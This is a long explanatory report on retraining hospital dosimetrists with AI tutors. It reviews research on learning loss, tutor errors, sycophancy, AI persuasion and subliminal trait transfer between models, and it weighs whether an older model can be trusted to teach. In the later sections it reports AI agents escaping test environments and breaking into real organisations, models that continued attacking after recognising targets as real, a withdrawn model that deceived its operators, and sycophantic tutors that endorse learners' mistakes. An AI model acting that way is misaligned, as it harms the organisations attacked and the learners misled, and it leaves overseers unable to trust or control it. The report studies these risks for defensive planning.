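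Delaying access to the AI may not be enough. In the Berlin trial, students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor seemed to gain less than those who had it throughout. Reading alone is a weak kind of attempt, and a confused reader may waste the ten minutes. An attempt probably helps most when it is short and produces something the tutor can respond to, such as a rough plan with a reason for each beam.

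None of these experiments tested reducing the AI's help gradually. A fair test would give two groups the same tutor, gradually reduce its help for one of them, and examine both without it some weeks later. Gradual reduction still makes sense for a hospital, because a trainee who had full support until her last lesson would have to make her first unaided plan with a patient waiting. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people had full help until it was withdrawn all at once, which may be partly why they coped badly.

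Every experiment here used unaided tests to measure learning, but none compared a tutor that set such tests regularly with one that didn't. Part of the argument for setting them is that people badly misjudge what AI has done for them. Contractor and Reyes asked the students without AI how much it would have raised their scores on the later test, and the average guess was 25.5 points, more than six times the true effect. The students with AI rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, even though they had learned more. A dosimetrist's impression that the lessons are going well is therefore weak evidence that she can plan without AI.

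Someone also has to supervise the tests. In an early version of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next version, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers got reliable results only after they switched recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. Hospital staff have more at stake than paid volunteers, so they have stronger reasons to learn properly, but also to hide it if they haven't.

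### Why an emergency makes this harder

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which created a mild version of the pressure that would tempt hospital staff to use an AI tutor as an assistant. Four programmers had the AI write everything, a reasonable choice given those instructions. They finished about five minutes sooner than the average programmer without AI, but scored 39% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

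The time students save by using AI may be the best indicator of how much learning they lose. Contractor and Reyes describe research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary-school students, in which most of the loss in exam scores came from AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as classmates who didn't use AI did just as well in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of records from the learning platform ALEKS, similarly links generative AI to less time on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them. These comparisons are observational, so the students who rushed may simply have been weaker or less interested.

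Contractor and Reyes's students had little reason to hurry, because they had 35 minutes in a laboratory with nothing else to do. Most used all of it, so the time that the AI saved on writing went into reading. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not hold where people can spend the saved time on something else. In a hospital that has just lost its planning system, a dosimetrist who finishes early would start on the next patient rather than use the time to learn.

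Her manager has the same incentive. He can count finished plans every evening, but he won't know how much his staff have learned until they take a test, which takes time they could spend on more plans. If the waiting list is long, he may choose to ignore it when staff ask an older model to do the work. A narrow program that can't build a plan for a live patient avoids this temptation, regardless of how well it teaches.

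Liu and colleagues doubt that a tutor that answers with questions will help much while easy answers remain so tempting. This is a strong objection for people using AI on their own, who can always open another chatbot, but an employer such as a hospital has more control. It could let some staff openly use an older model as an assistant on live work, with qualified people checking the results, while a few colleagues at a time study old cases with the tutor and have no plans due. The hospital would treat fewer patients in the first weeks than if everyone used the assistant, and its managers would have to accept this when the waiting list was at its longest.

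## Tutor errors and whether learners notice them

If people retain what a tutor teaches them, they also retain its mistakes, even after the tutor is withdrawn. When an assistant gets a dose plan wrong, the error affects one plan, and a qualified colleague who checks it has a fair chance of seeing the problem. When a tutor gives a dosimetrist the wrong dose limit for the spinal cord, the error can affect every plan she later makes near the spine. She is also unlikely to notice it, because she went to the tutor for exactly that knowledge. Such errors can occur even if the tutor is not trying to deceive anyone.

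A tutor can state something false or misjudge the learner's work. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, calls it a "missed error" when the chatbot overlooks or approves a mistake, for example by congratulating a pupil who has written that 7 × 8 = 54. A "false error" is when the chatbot treats correct work as wrong, for example by rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. Experienced staff could easily run into false errors if they use a sound method that the tutor doesn't expect.

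Even a careful reader can miss some errors. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a lesson in which a model taught a decision-making method using the example of choosing where to buy a drink. The model wrote that all four shops were within a 10-minute walk, then listed one as 15 minutes away. Each statement looked reasonable by itself. A teacher caught the contradiction before any student saw the lesson, but a learner new to the method might have assumed they had misunderstood it.

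A specialised tutor can be very accurate on familiar material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that human tutors in the Eedi trial found factual inaccuracies in only five of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, about 0.1%. One of the five was a stray word in Chinese characters. But the subject was school mathematics, and a tutor that mostly asks questions has few chances to state anything false.

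General-purpose models can do much worse on tasks that are too hard for them. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used an exercise designed to make GPT-3.5 err. After failing several times to fix a piece of faulty code, the chatbot told one student that the code was correct. Narrow programs have an advantage here. Tiffany Li (2025), in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, notes that systems that learned a subject from data are much more likely to produce wrong or incomplete lessons than systems that use rules written by experts.

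### An experiment with planted errors

To find out how often learners catch a tutor's mistakes, Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, programmed an introductory statistics chatbot to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They also had an online textbook and search engines. Participants could report a problem with any reply using a button below it, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage this.

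*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from Li's university, reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. On the same practice problems, people who encountered errors got 25 to 30% right, while a control group whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66% right.

This result is discouraging because the participants had better conditions than most learners get. The report button was a hint that the chatbot might be wrong, and the textbook was available to them. But many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or has the facts wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot must know better than they did because it was fluent and confident. People who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

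Non-native speakers of English and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Errors also lowered scores more among women and among people who had known less about statistics beforehand.

The study was quasi-experimental, and Li, Song and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effects. Random assignment alone did not determine who encountered errors, so other differences between the learners could explain some of the gap in scores. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 30 points or more, but they make its exact size uncertain. The scores also come from practice problems that people did with the chatbot available, so they don't show how long the false beliefs lasted. The 15% figure is the rate at which people reported errors, so people who felt a vague doubt but didn't report it count as having missed the error.

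Learners also overlook errors that AI tutors make on their own. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), people questioned an AI tutor about lecture material that was mostly new to them. Most said they had noticed no wrong answers, and nobody challenged one in the chat. Two machine-learning experts reviewed the answers and found most of them sound, but some contained factual errors.

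Li suggests that instructors might keep chatbots away from students who are first meeting a concept and introduce them once students know the basics. Under this advice, the hospital would give the tutor to senior dosimetrists but not to colleagues who never learned to plan. Yet the tutor could save those novices far more time, so withholding it from them would remove much of its value. As a compromise, a person or a narrow program could teach the novices the basics before an older model took over.

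### Warnings and shorter answers

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a later paper by the same team (Li, Song and colleagues), reports another quasi-experiment, which tested two changes to the chatbot that might help learners cope with its errors. One version gave shorter replies, and another always expressed uncertainty. Shorter replies helped people detect logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. Always expressing uncertainty made people less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning.

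The mixed result makes sense, because doubt attached to every answer doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong. They can protect themselves only by trusting every answer less, including the correct ones. A signal that varied between lessons would probably help more, such as a mark on those an expert had checked.

General warnings have a similar weakness. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 pupils at a Tokyo school that their mathematics tutor could make mistakes, and told the others only to read its messages carefully. Somewhat surprisingly, the warned pupils asked for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but they got no more of the steps right. Because the tutor's messages were all correct, the trial didn't test whether a warning helps people catch real errors.

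### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

One experiment seems to contradict the finding that errors do harm. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners working on 12 mathematics problems to four groups. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners whose feedback was always right.

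Steinbach and colleagues think that learners who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. These learners were more confused and spent more time on the task than those without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than the group without feedback, perhaps because they found it harder to tell when to rely on it.

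This is little reassurance about a real tutor. People soon stop believing a tutor that is always wrong, but they come to trust one that is right 97% of the time, which makes its few errors persuasive. The trial also used identical questions before and after the feedback, so it shows that people got better at solving those particular problems, but not whether the improvement lasted.

The type of task may also explain why these learners coped better than the statistics students. People can often check feedback on a mathematics problem by working through it again, but they can't check a false definition that way. Dose planning involves both kinds of error. If a tutor recommends a bad beam angle, the planning software will calculate a poor dose and the trainee may see that something is wrong. If the tutor gives her the wrong limit for an organ, the software will still calculate the dose correctly,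 and she will approve a plan she should have rejected.

### Tutors that agree with a learner's mistake

A tutor can do harm just by agreeing with a learner's mistake. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and one cause is that developers train models to win favourable ratings from users. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of sycophancy on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts.

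Each student tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual faults in each. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. For one program, the chatbot had instructions to support whatever the student believed. For the other, they used a chatbot without those instructions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same automatic analysis of the student's misconceptions.

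With the ordinary chatbot, students closed on average 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. A similar proportion of the questions they asked each chatbot contained a misconception, but the ordinary chatbot tended to correct it, while the sycophantic one endorsed it and helped the student pursue it.

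Only the ordinary chatbot, not the sycophantic one, made students less confident in their wrong beliefs. But the number of correct beliefs they ended up with did not differ significantly between the two, so the experiment is stronger evidence of failed repairs than of failed learning.

Most of the students did not detect the sycophancy. Afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five mentioned only things like tone or formatting. The students also rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability. Some blamed themselves, assuming they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions.

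Bo and colleagues deliberately made the sycophancy strong, and they gave the ordinary chatbot an unusual advantage by supplying it with analysis that drew on the exercise's solutions. The difference between two real tutors would probably be smaller. Correction also doesn't always work. One student rejected a sound warning from the ordinary chatbot and then gave the chatbot a lower rating for reliability.

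Sycophancy also complicates the advice that learners should attempt a problem before the tutor helps. If a trainee explains the reasons for her rough plan, a good tutor can find the flaw in her thinking, but a sycophantic one has more to agree with. In Bo and colleagues' pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked open questions that revealed little of what they believed. It is probably safest for the trainee to make her attempt and for the tutor to compare it with an expert-approved solution.

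An organisation that keeps an older model for teaching would need to test the exact version it plans to use, since two versions with nearly the same name can differ in how sycophantic they are. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

### Failures over longer conversations

Most tests of a model's accuracy use single questions, but a lesson may involve dozens of exchanges. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as tutors of mathematics, physics and chemistry, using both single questions and conversations in which the student speaks five to eight times. Ten were open-weight models, mostly released in 2024, and the other was GPT-5-mini. Three other language models judged whether each reply was harmful, and two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample of these judgements and mostly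 agreed with them.

Hazra and colleagues stress that "pedagogical" harm, which covers too much trust in the AI's authority, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it, appeared in 17.7% of single replies but in 77.8% of longer conversations. False or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps models get their facts right even as their teaching gets worse. However, the single questions and the conversations were different sets of tests, so conversation length may not be the only reason for either difference.

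An ordinary learner would not encounter failure rates this high, because the researchers wrote the student's messages to provoke failures, and in the longer conversations the student pushed harder with each message. The test could also count a correct answer as harmful if it did the student's thinking for her. For example, a student might ask whether x is 2, and the tutor might reply that x is 5 and show all the working. The test is therefore most relevant to a tired dosimetrist who keeps pressing for the answer, and it suggests that many models give in.

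The results also help in choosing among older models. Hazra and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably safer across all 11 of their categories of harm. But the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave false or misleading information less often than the 7-billion version in every subject, in both single questions and conversations. In conversations, its rate was 3 to 6%, compared with 11 to 16% for the smaller version and about 30% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A hospital with limited hardware might therefore have to accept more factual errors, though better hardware would not necessarily improve the teaching.

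### Whether relearners are safer than novices

People who once had a skill should be better at catching a tutor's errors than people who never had it, because some false statements will clash with what they remember. Some evidence supports this. In Steinbach and colleagues' trial, learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback, and in the planted-error study, learners who knew more were set back less by the chatbot's errors.

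Partial knowledge may not be enough for learners to notice a tutor's errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees, who already know a lot of medicine, were only 55% accurate at detecting false statements by AI. Their accuracy was 44% in complex clinical cases, where they would most want help.

Earlier knowledge can make things worse when the learner is the one who made the error. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied students in an introductory programming course who had to explain in plain English what pieces of code did. A simple AI program marked each explanation right or wrong and then showed model answers. The researchers set it to mark some explanations right regardless of their content.

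Students in an online survey recognised only 4% of the cases in which the program had approved a wrong answer. This is probably an underestimate, because 17 of the 36 admitted not reporting every error they noticed. Even in interviews, where students had to discuss each answer, they recognised only 32%. When survey participants later answered a similar question, they got it right 10% of the time if the program had wrongly approved their first answer, and 32% of the time if it had correctly rejected it.

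The stronger students recognised fewer of these errors than the weaker ones, and their later results suffered more. Li, Hsu and colleagues think the stronger students may have been more confident in their wrong answers. This is compatible with the evidence that knowledge helps learners notice tutor errors. A learner can check a tutor's false statement against what she knows, but when the tutor approves her own mistake, she sees no conflict with what she already believes.

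A relearner could face both situations in the same lesson. A dosimetrist who has completely forgotten a dose limit knows to look it up. If she half remembers it, she may state the wrong figure with some confidence, and a sycophantic tutor that agrees gives her no reason to check. Relearners may therefore be safer than novices from the tutor's mistakes but less safe from their own.

No study seems to have tested this with people who had lost an occupational skill. The programming students and medical trainees were learning their subjects for the first time, and people whose skills have faded over five years may have a different mix of knowledge and false confidence. Until this is tested, a hospital should not assume that its senior staff need less protection. Before the first lesson, it could ask them to write down the figures and rules they remember, and have someone check the list against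 a reliable source.

### How many errors would remain

Suppose a course teaches 200 separate points, the tutor is wrong about 3% of them, and learners catch 15% of its errors. The tutor makes six errors, and learners catch about one and miss about five. This is only an illustration, because the 15% comes from the planted-error study, which involved beginners in statistics, and the other numbers are invented.

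The table varies the tutor's error rate and the share of errors that learners catch. An error rate of 0.1% is roughly that of the Eedi trial, although the trial's rate was per message rather than per point, and a message may contain several points or none. The last column assumes that learners check every point against a manual and catch 90% of the errors that way.

| Tutor's error rate | Errors in 200 points | Left if learners catch 15% | Left if learners catch 50% | Left after checking every point |
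|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 3% | 6 | 5.1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 20 | 17 | 10 | 2 |

If the tutor had a 3% error rate, relearners who caught half the errors would finish the course with three false beliefs. If they checked every point, they would finish with less than one on average. At three minutes a point, checking would take ten hours, or about a quarter of a working week. Even the weaker tutor in the earlier example saved nearly two weeks, so checking would use up only part of the time saved.

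The checks would have to be compulsory, because the statistics learners had a textbook and could look up anything, but still missed most of the errors. The manual must also cover what the tutor teaches. If it covered only two-thirds of the 200 points, and learners caught 15% of the errors in the other third, about two errors would remain, nearly all in unwritten know-how.

Some tutor errors do much more harm than others, which a count does not measure. Five wrong menu commands would delay hospital staff by a few minutes, while one wrong dose limit could injure patients. Staff who learned from the same tutor may also share its errors, so a colleague checking a plan could approve a mistake that she was taught too. The person who checks a new dosimetrist's first plans should therefore have learned the job some other way, and the answer key for the unaided test should not come from the tutor.

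The hospital could also copy the planted-error study to measure what share of errors its own staff catch. An expert would put a few harmless mistakes into the lessons, tell staff some were there, and correct them all at the end of each day. If staff found two out of ten, the hospital would know it couldn't rely on them to find the tutor's real errors. The exercise might also make staff read more sceptically.

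## Whether an older model can be trusted to teach

The tutors in the last section misled people by mistake, and a hospital could catch many of those mistakes by checking lessons against a manual. Checking is less effective against a tutor that misleads people deliberately. A hospital that has just withdrawn one AI system for deceiving its operators has good reason to ask whether an older one might do the same.

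AI safety researchers call a model trusted when they judge it unlikely to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A tutor has to pass a broader test. It must be accurate enough for the subject, have no aims of its own, be unaltered, and be out of reach of the system that caused the crisis.

A model's age matters differently for each question. Older models are usually less accurate, because they have less information and none about guidelines published after their training ended. Hidden aims are probably less of a concern with older models, since sustained deception takes planning and they tend to plan less well. Age helps to show that a model is unaltered only if someone copied it before the crisis and kept the copy safe. It has almost no effect on whether the crisis system can reach the model, which depends on how the hospital has connected its computers.

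### Why an older model might be safer

When people have used a model for a year or two, researchers have published its faults, as Hazra and colleagues did for Qwen2.5, and a hospital can look them up before choosing the model. Nobody has had time to collect such results for a model released last month.

Older models are also generally worse at long, complicated tasks, such as misleading a trainee for several weeks. The tutor would have to keep its false statements consistent with one another and with whatever the trainee read elsewhere. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a highly capable research model used only internally, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. This fits the view that the most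 serious misbehaviour needs the most capable models, but one incident is weak evidence for it.

A model's age is a better safeguard than its weakness. A model that finished training in 2024 can't have learned anything from a system built in 2026, and that system can't access a copy kept on a disconnected disk since 2024.

Good teaching doesn't seem to require the newest model, since small models did about as well as large ones in StudentBench. However, those small models were recent. The dental trial tested an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, but the trial needs repeating before anyone relies on its results.

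### What an older model did in the July disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that older models behave better. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Each model was taking a security test that required it to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

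Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, behaved worst. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. Its written reasoning shows that it came to recognise the system as real in all four runs but didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that everything was a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

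Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. That interpretation suits a company that sells new models. Anthropic was also still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, when it published the account. But a company has little reason to invent bad behaviour by a model it sells, so the account of Opus 4.7 is probably accurate.

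A hospital therefore can't just ask for "an older model". Opus 4.7 would have met that description because it is older than Opus 4.8, which kept running through the withdrawal in June. The hospital needs a date and a better reason than "it is the previous version", such as "it finished training before the company adopted the method that investigators blame for the fault".

The disclosure also weakens the argument that a model can be trusted because it has a long, clean record. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six that had reached real organisations. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. A model may therefore have a clean record only because nobody has looked for incidents.

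Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a tutor misbehaved that rarely, a hospital that read 300 of its lessons would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. But the overall rate is misleading, because in most runs the model had no chance to attack anyone real. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs where it reached a real company, so its misbehaviour may have been rare only because it rarely reached one. A crisis is also an unusual situation, so a record of ordinary lessons is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in one.

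The incident's implications for teaching are less clear. The models in the test were instructed to attack something and ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, whereas a tutor is instructed to explain things and has no network to attack. The nearest equivalent would be a tutor that continued with an exercise after the trainee mentioned that the plan was for a patient due that afternoon. A hospital could easily test for that before the first lesson.

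A less capable model isn't necessarily safe. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through the behaviour of AI far below superintelligence. A weak tutor with no aims of its own could cause this by teaching every dosimetrist in a region the same wrong dose limit.

### Faults that related models may share

An older model from the same company may have the same fault that led to the newer one's withdrawal. The fault could have passed between them through training data, because companies now routinely train models on text that other models wrote. A model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text is unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

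van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that didn't follow the required number format, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Then they asked the student about its favourites.

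A student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers when its teacher had a strong preference for him, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. The effect was generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. It was almost absent in another model, Ministral-8B, and nobody yet knows why.

Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to tell lists written by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and it did little better than guessing. Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers paraphrase existing text, and the students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. Students picked up the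 preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Closely related models are most at risk. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did in 97% of training runs. When the two had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs. The typical effect in those runs also fell, from 35.3 percentage points to 2.5. Choosing a tutor from a different company should therefore reduce the risk of a shared trait but not remove it.

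Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small model without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

The amount of data matters as well. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the teacher was set up to be "evil" and the students learned from data that did not mention this. Students trained on 10,000 examples gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for those trained on 40,000 and 2.0% for a comparison group. A company that checked only a small trial run could miss a trait that appeared at full scale.

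These experiments are a reason for caution about related models, but they don't show that any company's older model shares a newer one's fault. The researchers planted the traits on purpose, and most were simple preferences. A habit of deceiving operators might pass between models more easily or less easily than a love of pandas. The effect also occurs in models trained on another model's output, and none of the experiments suggests that a person could acquire a trait by learning from a model.

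A model's being older is only partial evidence that it lacks the newer model's fault. It can't have inherited the fault from the newer model, but both may have inherited it from the same earlier model. The company may also have used the older model to write training data for the newer one, in which case the fault could have started in the model the hospital now wants as a tutor.

#### Using one model to check another

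Shared origins also make a second model less useful for checking the tutor's facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common among models with the same developer or architecture, and among more accurate models. Models from different developers can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

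The tutor in the earlier example makes six errors in a course of 200 points. If a second model were wrong on 3% of points independently of the tutor, it would miss about 0.2 of those six errors on average. If it shared half of the tutor's errors, it would miss three. The one-half figure is invented, but the example shows why it is better to check the tutor against a verified manual or with a retired colleague than with another chatbot.

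### Whether the stored copy is the original

A sound model can't be trusted to teach if someone has since changed it. A program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a model's files, and changing even one parameter gives a different hash. If the hospital recorded the hash when it first stored the model, staff can recalculate it during the crisis and compare the two. The recorded hash has to be kept somewhere the crisis system could not have edited it, such as on paper in a safe.

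A matching hash shows that the model's files haven't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the model was sound then. The hash also doesn't cover the software that runs the model or the instructions that tell it how to teach, so the hospital needs clean copies of those too.

Downloading a fresh copy during a crisis is riskier because the source may be under attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but the attackers had reached several of its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a researcher later found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May, although there was no evidence that this led to a breach. Neither event could have affected a copy that a hospital had stored in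 April.

Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyse the attack, and advised others to have one "vetted and ready before an incident". The attack also revived an argument about whether open-weight models are easier to trust. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the chip-maker Nvidia argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier, and that rigorous testing before release should determine whether an open model adds to the risk.

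Both companies have a commercial interest in their answers, and each is right about a different part of the problem. A hospital that holds the model's files can check that nobody has altered its tutor and keep it isolated from other systems. But the hospital can't read a model's aims from billions of parameters, and having the files doesn't make the lessons accurate. It needs to test the model's aims and accuracy, as Amodei says, whether or not the model is open.

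### How a tutor could influence people

A tutor with no access to the hospital's equipment could still affect patients through the people it trains. If it trains ten dosimetrists who each make several plans a week, its advice shapes thousands of plans a year and continues to do so long after the hospital has switched it off.

There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds, and that people are poor at noticing when it uses false claims to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader,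 typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

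The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A trainee's feeling that a lesson was good is therefore no evidence that its content was true.

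People should be harder to mislead when they are learning a technical skill, because some technical errors can be checked in a way that opinions about government policy can't. Planning software can expose a bad beam angle, for example, though not a wrong dose limit. The AI systems in the experiments were also instructed to persuade, and a tutor would not be.

Other differences make teaching riskier than the experiments. Participants already had opinions about public policy, while a trainee expects to believe a tutor. Learners also know less than they need to, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

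When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But these people usually had one short conversation on each topic, while a dosimetrist would spend weeks with her tutor and then use what it taught her every day. That repetition would probably make a false belief last. The experiments didn't test this, and the researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

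Using an older model doesn't solve the problem, because ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the persuaders in the experiments. Limiting how much the tutor can say at once is a more promising precaution. A hospital could instruct it to make one or two claims per message and cite the manual page that supports each, so the trainee has time to check them. The experiments suggest that this would make a tutor less persuasive, but nobody has tested whether it would make a dishonest one easier to catch.

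### Three cases

The table applies the four questions to three possible tutors. In each case, the hospital has just withdrawn a newer model that deceived its operators.

| Tutor | Accurate enough? | Aims of its own? | Altered? | Can the crisis system reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old open-weight model on an offline laptop | Doubtful for specialist facts | Probably too weak to deceive for long | The hospital can check, if it recorded a hash | No |
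| Last year's hosted model from the company whose new model failed | Probably better | Depends on why the new model failed | Only the company can check | Possibly |
| Old model with live access to the newer one | Depends on what the newer model sends | The newer model's aims matter too | Its answers can change even if its parameters don't | Yes |

The laptop model is easy to isolate, but it may lack the knowledge to teach well. A model that fits on an ordinary laptop has to be small, and in Hazra and colleagues' tests the smaller version of Qwen2.5 made more factual errors than the large one. It also lacks any guideline issued in the past two years. A hospital could reasonably trust it to quiz staff on pages from a checked manual and explain those pages in other words, but shouldn't rely on it to supply dose limits from memory.

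With last year's hosted model, the hospital mostly has to trust the company. It never has the model's files, so it can't calculate a hash, and the company can change the model or its instructions at any time. The failed model may also have been able to reach the company's systems. In the July incident, OpenAI found that its models had broken into its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Those steps are sensible, but a customer can't confirm them.

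Whether the hospital can trust the older model to teach therefore depends on why the new one failed. Nobody had accused the models withdrawn in June 2026 of deceiving anyone, so continuing to use Opus 4.8 as a tutor would have been reasonable, at least given what people knew then. If the new model had deceived its operators and nobody knew why, the hospital should assume that last year's model might do the same. It would do better to use a narrow program, a manual or another company's model until outside investigators had found the cause and checked the older model for it.

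An old model with live access to the newer one can't be trusted to teach, however good its record is. It might ask the newer model difficult questions and pass the answers on to a trainee who believes they come from a system her hospital has approved. It can't screen those answers reliably, because it would ask only about things it didn't know. The newer model can also influence the lessons indirectly if both models can read and write the same folder of teaching notes. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents had unexpectedly begun to communicate through a piece of internal software, so a hospital should look for shared storage as well as obvious connections.

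The hospital could use the old model again once it had cut the link to the newer model and replaced any notes, instructions or stored conversations that the newer model could have changed. Those changes could still affect the old model after the link was cut.

### Evidence that would earn trust

A hospital can collect evidence that a particular copy of a model is good enough for a stated task, though it can't establish that the model is trustworthy in general. Teaching dosimetrists to plan treatments is too broad a task to test, but the hospital can test how well the copy quizzes them on chapters 3 to 6 of a manual the hospital has checked and uses those chapters to explain their mistakes.

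To check accuracy, an expert could mark a random sample of the tutor's statements on those chapters. If she checks 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of the 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. A rate just under 1% could still leave two errors in a course of 200 points. Sampling is enough for menu commands, but someone should check every dose limit.

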